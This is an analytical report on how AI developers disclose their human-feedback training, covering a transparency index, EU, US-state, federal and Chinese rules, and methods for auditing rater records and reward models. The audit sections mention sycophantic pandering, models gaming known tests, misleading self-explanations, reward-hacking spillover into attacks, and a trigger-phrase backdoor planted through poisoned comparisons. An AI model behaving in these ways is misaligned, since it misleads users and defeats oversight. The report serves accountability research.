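The table gives each company's total and its results on some of the questions most closely related to human feedback. "Data" is a score out of 12 for explaining where training data came from, including data from raters and users. "Behaviour" is a score out of four for stating the allowed behaviours, the preferred style of answer and the model's standing instructions, and for letting users see the model's intermediate reasoning. Both scores are calculated from published percentages.

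| Company and model | Total | Data (of 12) | Lists the abilities targeted in post-training | Lists safety measures added in post-training | Reports how well they work | Behaviour (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 7 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 11 | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
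| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 4 | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | No | No | No | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | No | No | No | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | No | No | No | 3 |

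The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that this explains their scores, because business customers have lawyers and engineers who ask about training data before they buy, while most people who use a chatbot at home never ask. The explanation fits, although Amazon also sells to businesses and scored only 39.

Companies are much more open about how a model should behave than about the data it learned from. On average they earned 67% of the points for behaviour and 31% of those for data. xAI is the extreme case, with three of the four points for behaviour and none of the 12 for data.

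### The questions closest to human feedback

Seven of the indicators directly concern human feedback or the training that uses it. The scores below come from the published breakdown of Anthropic's total and from two reports that give the scorers' reasons, the *OpenAI Transparency Report* and the *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Both reports are by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), where the index is based.

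| Subject | What earns the point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' data | Naming the five largest sources, such as a chatbot | 0 | 0 |
| Notice to users | Saying how users learn that their data goes into training | 1 | 0 |
| New human data | Naming the five largest suppliers, such as a labelling firm | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions | Giving the instructions sent to each supplier | 0 | 0 |
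| Workers | Giving pay, main countries and protections | 0 | 0 |
| Training stages | Listing every stage | 0 | 0 |
| Objectives | Describing what each stage does | 0 | 0 |

Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none of these seven points. Subtracting DeepSeek's other points from its total shows that it earned the two for stages and objectives. Meta earned points for instructions, stages and objectives in the previous edition but lost all three with Llama 4, for which it published no technical report.

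IBM earned all seven, but partly because some of the questions didn't apply. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM got its point for instructions because it had created no new human-generated data for the model. (IBM could still have used preference data that somebody else had collected, which the index counts as a public dataset.) This scoring is fair, since a company without raters has no instructions to publish, but it means that the best result in the index's history isn't evidence of a company being open about its raters.

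Anthropic disclosed some relevant information even where it scored zero. The company says it hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model, and it publishes wellbeing standards for the firms that supply them. It lost the point about workers because it gave no pay figures. It had also published instructions for raters in earlier research papers, but the scorers couldn't tell whether those instructions still applied. A dated statement that they were still in use might have been enough to earn the point.

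### What full marks would leave out

A company that earned every point in the second table would still tell readers less about its human feedback than they might expect, because several of the sample answers are very short.

For objectives, the sample answer describes one stage with the words "RLHF aligns model outputs with human preference judgments," which would be true of InstructGPT and of GPT-4o both before and after the sycophancy update. For users' data, the sample answer names a chatbot and a social media platform, so OpenAI could have earned this point by naming ChatGPT, without saying whether it trained on the text of chats, thumbs-up votes or both.

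The point about workers requires a company to name any country where at least a quarter of them live. No nationality reached that share in OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors, so if the contractors lived in their countries of nationality, OpenAI could have met this part of the requirement without naming any country.

None of the 100 indicators is devoted to reward models. They come up in the notes on energy, carbon and water, which require a company to make clear whether its figures include the training of other models, such as reward models. Companies earn no points for disclosing what their reward models reward, how they weight different reward signals, or how often their raters agree. This is a little surprising, because Nathan Lambert and Stephen Casper, who both called for disclosure about reward models in 2023, were among the reviewers of the 2025 indicators.

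The index covers a whole industry, from water use to whistleblowers, and human feedback is a small part of that. Because of this breadth, a company could refuse to answer all seven questions in the second table and still score 93. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that develops open models, objected to the first edition on similar grounds, arguing that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product and presented this as transparency about the model. The 2025 edition is stricter (55 of its indicators are new), but the objection still has some force. For example, all 13 companies earned the point for publishing a change log, but OpenAI's log for ChatGPT had not mentioned the new training signal in April 2025.

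### The companies' reasons

Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google sometimes gave more specific reasons, saying that details of training data could help people poison the data and that figures on computing power could help competitors and "bad actors" reconstruct its methods.

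These reasons are stronger for some items, such as a list of the best data suppliers, than for others, such as raters' hourly pay. Wan and colleagues also point out that Anthropic and Google both earned the point for describing how they protect their models from theft, a highly sensitive subject. Evidently a company can disclose something useful about such a subject without revealing the details it needs to keep secret.

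### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their training

Developers put most of what they disclose about training in system cards, the reports they publish with their models. The table combines information from the Claude 4 and o3 cards with information the two companies provided for the index or had published elsewhere.

| | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | o3 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Labelling services, paid contractors and in-house teams | "Human trainers and researchers" |
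| Pay and protection | Wellbeing standards for suppliers, no pay figures | Not disclosed |
| Users' data | Data from users who opted in | Information that users "provide or generate" |
| AI-generated data | Some "generated internally"; which models made it, and what for, is proprietary | Not disclosed |
| Training stages | No complete list | "Large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", with no complete list |

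Anthropic earned the point for disclosing how it acquires data and OpenAI didn't, though their passages are quite similar. Anthropic's lists contractors, users and internal generation separately, while OpenAI's combines some of these as "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The scorers had to set a threshold, and Anthropic's version is clearer. But a reader couldn't work out from either passage whether a given behaviour came from a contractor's ranking, a user's vote or an AI judge.

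The entry on users' data shows why such statements need dates. Anthropic's card refers to users who had opted in, while its answer about how it notifies users mentions opt-out notices in the app. The two statements probably differ because Anthropic changed its policy on training with users' chats in the months after it released Claude 4. A user who read only one of them would be wrong about the default for part of the year.

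OpenAI has since described its data in two further documents, as required by new laws in Europe and California. In its EU summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes the text as a mixture of publicly available data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and "human-generated text". Its statement under California's training-data law, AB 2013, lists "human-labelled and user data" among its sources, as Orr noted in the study described earlier. The Californian wording is more informative because it at least mentions labels. Readers of the EU summary might not realise that "human-generated text" could involve people's preferences, since a vote or a ranking is hardly text. But the Californian wording would have been accurate for GPT-4o both before and after OpenAI added users' votes as a reward signal, so it would not have revealed that change.

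Forms that sort data by volume can also obscure small datasets that have a large effect on a model's behavior. OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If it also had a million preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each, they would come to a billion tokens, or at most 0.01% of the total, and a summary of the main ingredients could reasonably leave them out. Yet they might have more influence than most of the other text on whether the chatbot flatters its users. The index has a milder version of this problem because it has developers list the five largest sources of each kind of data by volume.

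OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their most specific information about rewards after making mistakes. OpenAI described its mix of reward signals after the sycophancy episode, and Anthropic gave a figure for the chains of thought exposed to its reward function after discovering a technical error. These accounts were useful and show that the companies can write about rewards in some detail without obvious harm. But readers who rely on them learn about a reward only after it has gone wrong.

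### What a model should do, and what it was rewarded for

OpenAI publishes a behaviour specification called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. These documents are among the most readable that AI companies release. They help users tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or company policy, and they give critics a specific policy to dispute. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a drug's side effects, for example, users can check whether its specification calls for the refusal or says that it should answer medical questions.

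A specification, however, describes how a developer intends a model to behave, while training pushes the model towards whatever earns reward. With GPT-4o the two differed, and this could happen without anyone lying. In the invented example of the business plan, the developer could have published a specification calling for candour however much weight it gave to users' votes.

The gap between what a developer says it intends and what it rewards may be narrower where an AI judge applies written principles. If Anthropic's judges apply the text of the constitution, publishing it reveals part of the reward as well as the intention. Readers would still need to know what happens when two principles conflict and how much the judge's score counts relative to other signals. They would also need to know whether the judge sees the whole document or a shorter version, which a company could state in one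 sentence.

Eight of the 13 companies list the safety measures they add in post-training, and five of those match each measure to a risk. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI report how well the measures work, and no company publishes the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Readers of the lists from the five companies that don't report this can learn that a company trained its model to refuse certain requests, but not how often the model refuses them.

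### Open recipes

Developers can release a model's weights and still disclose little else about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the models that the index scored, and the three developers averaged about 30 points. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The recipe must include a list of all the training data that is public or can be obtained from others, and where to get it.

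The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, disclosed much more about Tülu 3. It published the prompts, preference data, training code and a reward model, along with the finished chatbots. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore count the languages in the prompts, or test the effect of changing the drift penalty or leaving out a stage. They can also compare the reward model's scores for a candid answer and a flattering one. Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data is not public. The institute's Olmo models are more open because the training data for their base models is public too. Neither series appears in the index because Wan and colleagues score only companies, so the table of scores leaves out some of the most open developers.

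Much of what outsiders know about reward models depends on releases like these. Researchers used public reward models for both the one-word test and RewardBench 2. They can't run either on the reward models behind ChatGPT or Claude unless the companies give them access.

OpenAI or Anthropic might find it harder to do the same. Most of the preferences in Tülu 3's data came from an AI judge, so the institute had few raters whose privacy it needed to protect. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, so even this open recipe depends on a closed model whose preferences came from undisclosed training. The institute's data also contained no private conversations from hundreds of millions of users. A company whose data does contain such conversations can't simply post its preference data online, but it could still publish its training stages, the weights on its reward signals and the instructions it gives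 to raters.

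## What does the law require?

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to publish how it chose its raters, what it told them or what its reward model rewards. Some rules require developers to give parts of this information to a regulator, usually in confidence. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on what developers train a model to optimise, and China's rules go furthest on raters and their instructions. In the United States, three state laws cover catastrophic risks and a fourth covers training data. The federal government has a memorandum on buying chatbots and a voluntary accord with six companies.

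In the table, "partly" means that the subject falls under a broader question, though the rule doesn't name it.

| Rule | Rater selection | Instructions | Reward models | Training objectives | Evaluations | Outside audit | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Most capable models only | No | Regulators, on request |
| EU Model Reports | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | EU AI Office |
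| EU public training summary | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Public |
| California's AB 2013 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Public |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | No | No | Catastrophic risks only | Illinois only, from 2028 | Mostly the public |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Partly | No | No | Partly | If the agency asks | No | Government customers |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | The company's board |
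| China's chatbot rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Regulators |

None of these rules requires developers to routinely report several items from the previous sections: how often raters agree, what they earn, how accurate the reward model is, how much weight each reward signal gets, and how much of a model's written reasoning was exposed to the reward. A regulator with general powers could still request this information, but its staff would have to think to ask for it.

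### What the EU requires developers to write down

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, the documentation must describe the training methods, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". No other law comes as close to requiring developers to describe the reward used in training.

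Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, which covers the leading chatbots. These developers must document their evaluation methods and results, and describe in detail their measures for adversarial testing and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". RLHF is a method of both alignment and fine-tuning, so a developer that relied on it would almost certainly have to describe it.

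The Annex is less clear about how much a developer must write, because it requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, recommends 400 words for the whole training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main choices. The form's sample answer covers post-training in one sentence: the developer trains the model on a dataset of human preferences, going through it ten times, to align the model with human values and make it more useful. A regulator reading that answer wouldn't know whose preferences they were or how the developer turned them into scores.

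The hypothetical chatbot described earlier gives a candid answer when users' votes have a weight of 0.5 and a flattering one when the weight is 0.75. In both cases, its developer could write that it designed the model to produce answers that a reward model and users rate highly.

The Annex could be read more strictly, because it also requires developers to describe "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Nobody could do that for each of the several hundred billion parameters in a model, so the drafters may have meant settings such as the weight on users' votes. The form repeats the phrase without defining it, so a developer that left such settings out would have a reasonable defence, at least until the European Commission or a court settles the meaning.

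Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories agree to give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, on request, any additional information it needs for its work. They also agree to update their confidential documentation when a new version of a model makes it out of date, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. If a chatbot suddenly started flattering people, the AI Office could request the documentation from before and after the update and compare the two, though the change would show up only if the developer had written enough detail.

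### Which readers get which answers

The form uses tiered disclosure. Each item has tick boxes showing who may receive it, and most of the items most closely related to human feedback go only to regulators.

| Item | AI Office and national authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages and what the model optimises | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices | Yes | No |
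| How the developer obtained, selected and annotated its data | Yes | No |
| Checks for bias in the data | Yes | No |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it used data from users | Yes | Yes |

Only the entry on annotation could cover raters, since it includes the "methods and resources used to annotate data". But the form's recommended length is 300 words for everything about how a developer obtained and selected data, from web pages to licensed archives. A developer that kept to that length would have room for perhaps two sentences about raters.

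The form has no column for information intended for the public, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their answers. The AI Office doesn't receive the form automatically. It has to request specific items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. It must also protect any trade secrets it receives. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office.

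Companies that build products on a model get somewhat less information, because Annex 12 of the EU AI Act entitles them to details of the type, origin and curation of the data but not of training methods or objectives. Under the Code they can request more if they need it to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. The maker of a tutoring app could reasonably ask how often the model gives in when a pupil insists on a wrong answer, but would have more trouble arguing that it needed the raters' instructions.

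### Reports on how a model should behave

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. For each one, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report covering the model's risks and the tests they ran. The report must also include a behaviour specification that states the principles the developer wants the model to follow, how the model should rank different principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its standing instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) reproduces the relevant passage.

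GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* recommends judging whether such a specification is complete by comparing it with the company's advertising, its safety framework and the evaluations elsewhere in the Model Report. For example, if a company advertised its chatbot as a supportive companion but its specification didn't say how to balance support against candour, a reviewer would have found a gap. This comparison is a good test of how a developer intends its model to behave, but it doesn't show which behaviour the developer rewards in training.

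The chapter also requires outside evaluators to test models for systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as when a developer can't find anyone qualified. Signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which the Code describes in terms of strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people. That probably doesn't cover sycophancy such as a chatbot praising a bad business plan. The evaluators have to measure risks, but they don't have to check who rated the answers or how.

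### What the EU public gets to read

Developers must also publish a summary of what they trained a model on, at the latest when they put it on the EU market. This applies to open-source models too, although most of those are exempt from the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends the summary to every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Three of its sections concern feedback:

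- User data. Developers answer yes or no on whether they trained on people's interactions with the model, and do the same for their other services. They then describe in general terms which services supplied the data.
- Synthetic data. This section explicitly includes AI feedback. Developers name any AI model on the market that they used to produce it, and give some information about any private one.
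- Other sources. Human-labelled datasets that the developer commissioned go here, along with human data from reinforcement learning. The template provides a box for a narrative description and sets no minimum length.

The section on synthetic data is the most useful of the three. A developer that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge answers, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Tülu 3, would have to name GPT-4o. Readers could then check the new model for GPT-4o's preferences, but the developer would not have to disclose the judge's principles and rubrics.

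The yes-or-no questions are much weaker. A company that had already answered "yes" because it trained on chats could start training on thumbs-up votes without changing its answer. Readers would have wanted to know about roughly this kind of change to ChatGPT in April 2025.

The Commission left these details out on purpose. Its notice lists "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models" among the things the template protects. The template's chief aim is to help people exercise legal rights, especially copyright, so it requires more detail about data that bears on those rights. Large developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, but they can describe all their human ratings in a sentence.

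A summary would also have come too late for the GPT-4o episode. Developers update a summary every six months when they train on new data, or sooner if the change is significant. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the first summary isn't due until 2 August 2027, about 18 months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce any of this in the first year. From 2 August 2026, it can demand information, require access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

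According to the European Commission, the AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and request corrections, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

The Act doesn't make clear whether access to a model includes access to its reward model. It gives the Commission power to evaluate the general-purpose model a company has released, by querying it or by other technical means such as inspecting source code. A developer could argue that this power doesn't cover its reward model, which it never released. The Commission could reply that it can't assess what a model optimises without access to the reward model.

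### Training data in California

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used to train their systems. The statute counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers preference data. xAI has challenged the law in court.

A developer that uses labelled data must describe the types of labels. For the records used to train a reward model, "pairwise preferences" would probably be enough. The developer must also disclose the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain personal information, whether it cleaned or modified them and why, and whether it used synthetic data. These requirements do not cover the people who applied the labels or what the developer told them.

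The most revealing item developers must disclose is when they first used the datasets. If a company listed users' votes as a separate dataset, with a date, readers could see when it began training on them. But because the summary is high-level, a company could group votes, chats and contractors' rankings under one heading with one range of dates.

Developers must post new documentation before they release a substantial modification, which includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs. A company that expected an update to be minor, as OpenAI did in April 2025, might conclude in good faith that it didn't need to post any.

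### Catastrophic risks in three states

California's other law, SB 53, has also been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The idea behind it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is that companies design their own ways of managing risk and publish the evidence, and the government gets the means to verify their claims.

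Large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most questions about human feedback. It requires a single incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through such things as help with biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Flattery that harms people across millions of separate conversations doesn't meet that definition. The statute mentions reinforcement learning in its rule for calculating how much computing power went into a model.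 Developers must count the computation they spent on reinforcement learning, but they don't have to disclose what they rewarded the model for.

A company can decide for itself whether its framework should cover loopholes in its training tasks. It might include them because experiments have shown that a model trained on exploitable tasks can go on to attack other organisations' systems. Anything the company then published about those loopholes would be subject to the ban on misleading statements.

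New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for such reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

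If the Illinois auditors measure each company against its own safety framework, the audits will cover human feedback only where that framework does. Auditors could find no problems at a company even if nobody outside it had ever seen its reward model.

### A memorandum on buying chatbots

The US government's purchasing rules contain the most detailed federal questions about post-training. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' finances, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It tells agencies how to apply President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Models that agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers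 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way for users to report answers that break the two principles. A company that already publishes a system card would have little new to write.

An agency that needs more can ask about the following, among other things:

- Actions before or during post-training that affect how factual the answers are.
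- Standing instructions to the model, particularly on what to do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- The types of output that filters block.
- Red teaming for bias, and the methods and results of bias tests.
- Any training or development outside the United States, with the activity and the country.
- Any changes made to comply with another government's rules.

The list doesn't include raters or reward models. This is an odd gap in a document about political bias, because choosing raters and writing their instructions are two of the most direct ways to give a chatbot a political lean. An agency could use bias tests to detect a lean like the one Santurkar and colleagues found in text-davinci-003. But the principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding ideology, and a test can't show intent, though the raters' instructions might.

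An agency could still ask for them. Vought introduces the list with "such as", so the items are only examples, and an agency can request anything that bears directly on the two principles. From one item on the list, an agency might learn where raters live. If a contractor in Manila ranks a model's answers, that is arguably development outside the United States, and the vendor would have to name the country and the activity. Vought doesn't address whether rating counts as development, but on a broad reading, federal buyers could learn something about raters that no state law requires companies to disclose.

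Reward models are harder to obtain. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". A reward model consists of weights, so an agency that demanded a copy would go against that advice. It could instead ask for test results, such as how the reward model scored pairs of answers that differed only in their political slant. Those results would serve the agency's purpose better than weights it had no staff to examine.

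Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put the memorandum's requirements into their procurement policies. They should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But agencies often buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer is willing to tell them. The requirements don't apply to national security systems or to models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, although Vought encourages some checks on both. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It has no provision for publishing vendors' answers, so a citizen using a government chatbot wouldn't see them.

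### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

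According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and until a company has written its standards, its auditor will have little to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

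Whether these audits cover human feedback depends on what the companies put in the standards. Controls on alignment during training could well include a check that reward signals match the behaviour specification, or a limit on how much of a model's reasoning can affect the reward. The commitments published by the White House mention alignment in "critical areas" and models that get into systems unexpectedly, but not raters, reward models or publication.

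The government's own testing scheme is even more secretive. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June 2026, with classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and possible government access for up to 30 days before a release. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that only selected companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore can't argue about what is missing, as they can under most confidential regimes, which at least publish their questions.

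### China's rules on raters

China regulates the work of raters more closely than either the EU or the US. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, developers who use people to label data must write clear and specific rules for them, train them, and check samples of their work. When regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain how its algorithms work, the source, size and type of its training data, and its labelling rules, a type of instruction that Western developers seldom publish.

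Companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and a filing before offering the chatbots to the public. The filing includes the labelling rules, the results of a self-assessment and the questions used for testing.

A 2024 technical standard on generative AI security sets out what officials expect. Companies should test labellers before qualifying them, allow enough time for each task, and not let the same person both label and review within one task. At least one reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety, but reviewers need only check a sample of labels about usefulness. Western researchers have for years asked companies to disclose some of these details, such as the time allowed per task.

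These rules go well beyond disclosure because the same standard defines what counts as unsafe. Its list of risks opens with content that violates "core socialist values", and safety labelling has to cover those risks. So the regulator who reads the instructions also decides what many of them should contain. Because the filings are confidential, Chinese users can't see how raters learned to treat a question about, say, Tiananmen Square. M-26-04 is far milder and applies only to what the government buys, but it also connects questions about training with a government's view of what a chatbot should say.

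### Questions from investigators

US investigators can demand more information about post-training than any standing disclosure rule requires, but only from one company or group of companies at a time. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had sent to OpenAI. The agency was investigating false statements that ChatGPT made about real people and a leak of users' data. It asked how OpenAI had trained and refined its models, including the role people played, and how the company assessed risks before a release. A complete reply would have covered much of the checklist that Casper and colleagues published that same month. But such replies are confidential, and the public has not seen OpenAI's.

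In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. Its questions included how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The FTC came close to asking about the measures a company uses to choose between finished versions of a chatbot, and none of the laws in the table covers those measures.

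In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests for such outputs before release, a procedure for reporting incidents, and audits by outside groups that could publish their findings without the company's approval. No statute gives auditors of AI companies the right to publish without approval. The letter was a request and did not create that right, but its signatories can sue under existing consumer protection laws. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI subpoenas, which legally require a response.

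## How could an auditor tell whether a disclosure is true?

An auditor reviewing the form for Wren 2.1, the imaginary chatbot described earlier, would need to check separately whether the documents are accurate, whether the developer followed the process they describe, and whether the finished chatbot behaves as claimed. A company could copy its raters' agreement rate correctly from one database and then train the model on another. It could also train the model as it said and still end up with a chatbot that flatters people.

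| Question | Example from the form | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the documents accurate? | Pairs of raters agreed 70% of the time | The raw comparison records |
| Did the developer follow the process? | Every rating kept; users' votes not used | Training code, logs, saved versions of the model, and staff who can explain them |
| Does the chatbot behave as claimed? | It drops a correct answer in 11% of cases when the user objects | At least the ability to query the released model, and preferably its weights |

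Anyone with an account can start checking the last row. The other two rows require outside-the-box access to materials such as training logs, which an auditor can't get by prompting the chatbot.

### Why querying the chatbot is not enough

Even for the last row, queries have serious limits, which Casper and colleagues describe in their paper on access. A chatbot accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and a clean result covers only the prompts they chose. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Many services also run a separate filter over the model's answers, and someone who sees only the final output can't tell whether the training or the filter prevented a bad answer. The chatbot's own explanations don't help much, since they often don't match how it reached the answer.

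Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to show what deeper access adds. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to users' politics. With query access alone, the auditor can only compare its answers to self-declared conservatives and liberals. With access to the weights, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information about the user's politics on which to base its pandering, which is stronger evidence than many transcripts that show no pandering. I expect few large chatbots to pass this test, though, because a phrase like "as a conservative" in the prompt will usually affect the activations whether or not the model panders.

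An auditor with access to the weights can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples to see whether a behaviour that post-training was supposed to remove comes back.

Auditors still need to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Documents describe the model the developer meant to release, which may not be the one the public uses. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore send the same prompts to those weights and to the public service, and check that the answers match.

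Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers, so that they get results but can't copy the weights. Auditors could write their programs using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would then run them on the real ones. For more flexible access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. With the remote options, the auditor has to trust the developer to run the program on the right model, which is a drawback when the audit is meant to check the developer's honesty.

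### Sampling the records

Wren's reward model learned from 240,000 comparisons, too many to reread. Fortunately, an auditor can learn a lot from a few hundred. If a share p of the records has some fault, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives the sample size for a 95% chance of meeting at least one faulty record:

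n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The required sample size, n, is 299 for a fault in 1% of records and about 3,000 for a fault in 0.1%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 is enough for the 1% fault whether there are 240,000 comparisons or 24 million.

To compare the records with the instructions, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Get an index of every record, and check its length against the training logs and the labelling firms' invoices. Otherwise the developer could leave out an embarrassing batch.
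2. Draw the sample at random, without letting the developer choose.
3. Have newly trained people rate the same pairs, using the instructions in force on the date of each record and without seeing the original choice.
4. Compare the two sets of ratings, and sort the disagreements by topic, rater, supplier and date.

Some disagreement between raters is normal. If a developer reports 72.6% agreement, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and the new raters are similar to the original ones, a sample of 299 pairs should usually give a figure between about 67% and 78%. A result of 60% would suggest that the reported figure is wrong or that the original raters were following different rules. The direction of the disagreements can be more informative than their number. If the original raters nearly always chose the more flattering answer when the two groups disagreed, they may have been following an unwritten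 instruction.

A sample will probably miss a fault that appears in very few records. Suppose a saboteur has planted 24 bad comparisons among the 240,000, and all 24 teach the model to obey a trigger phrase. A sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of nearly 30,000.

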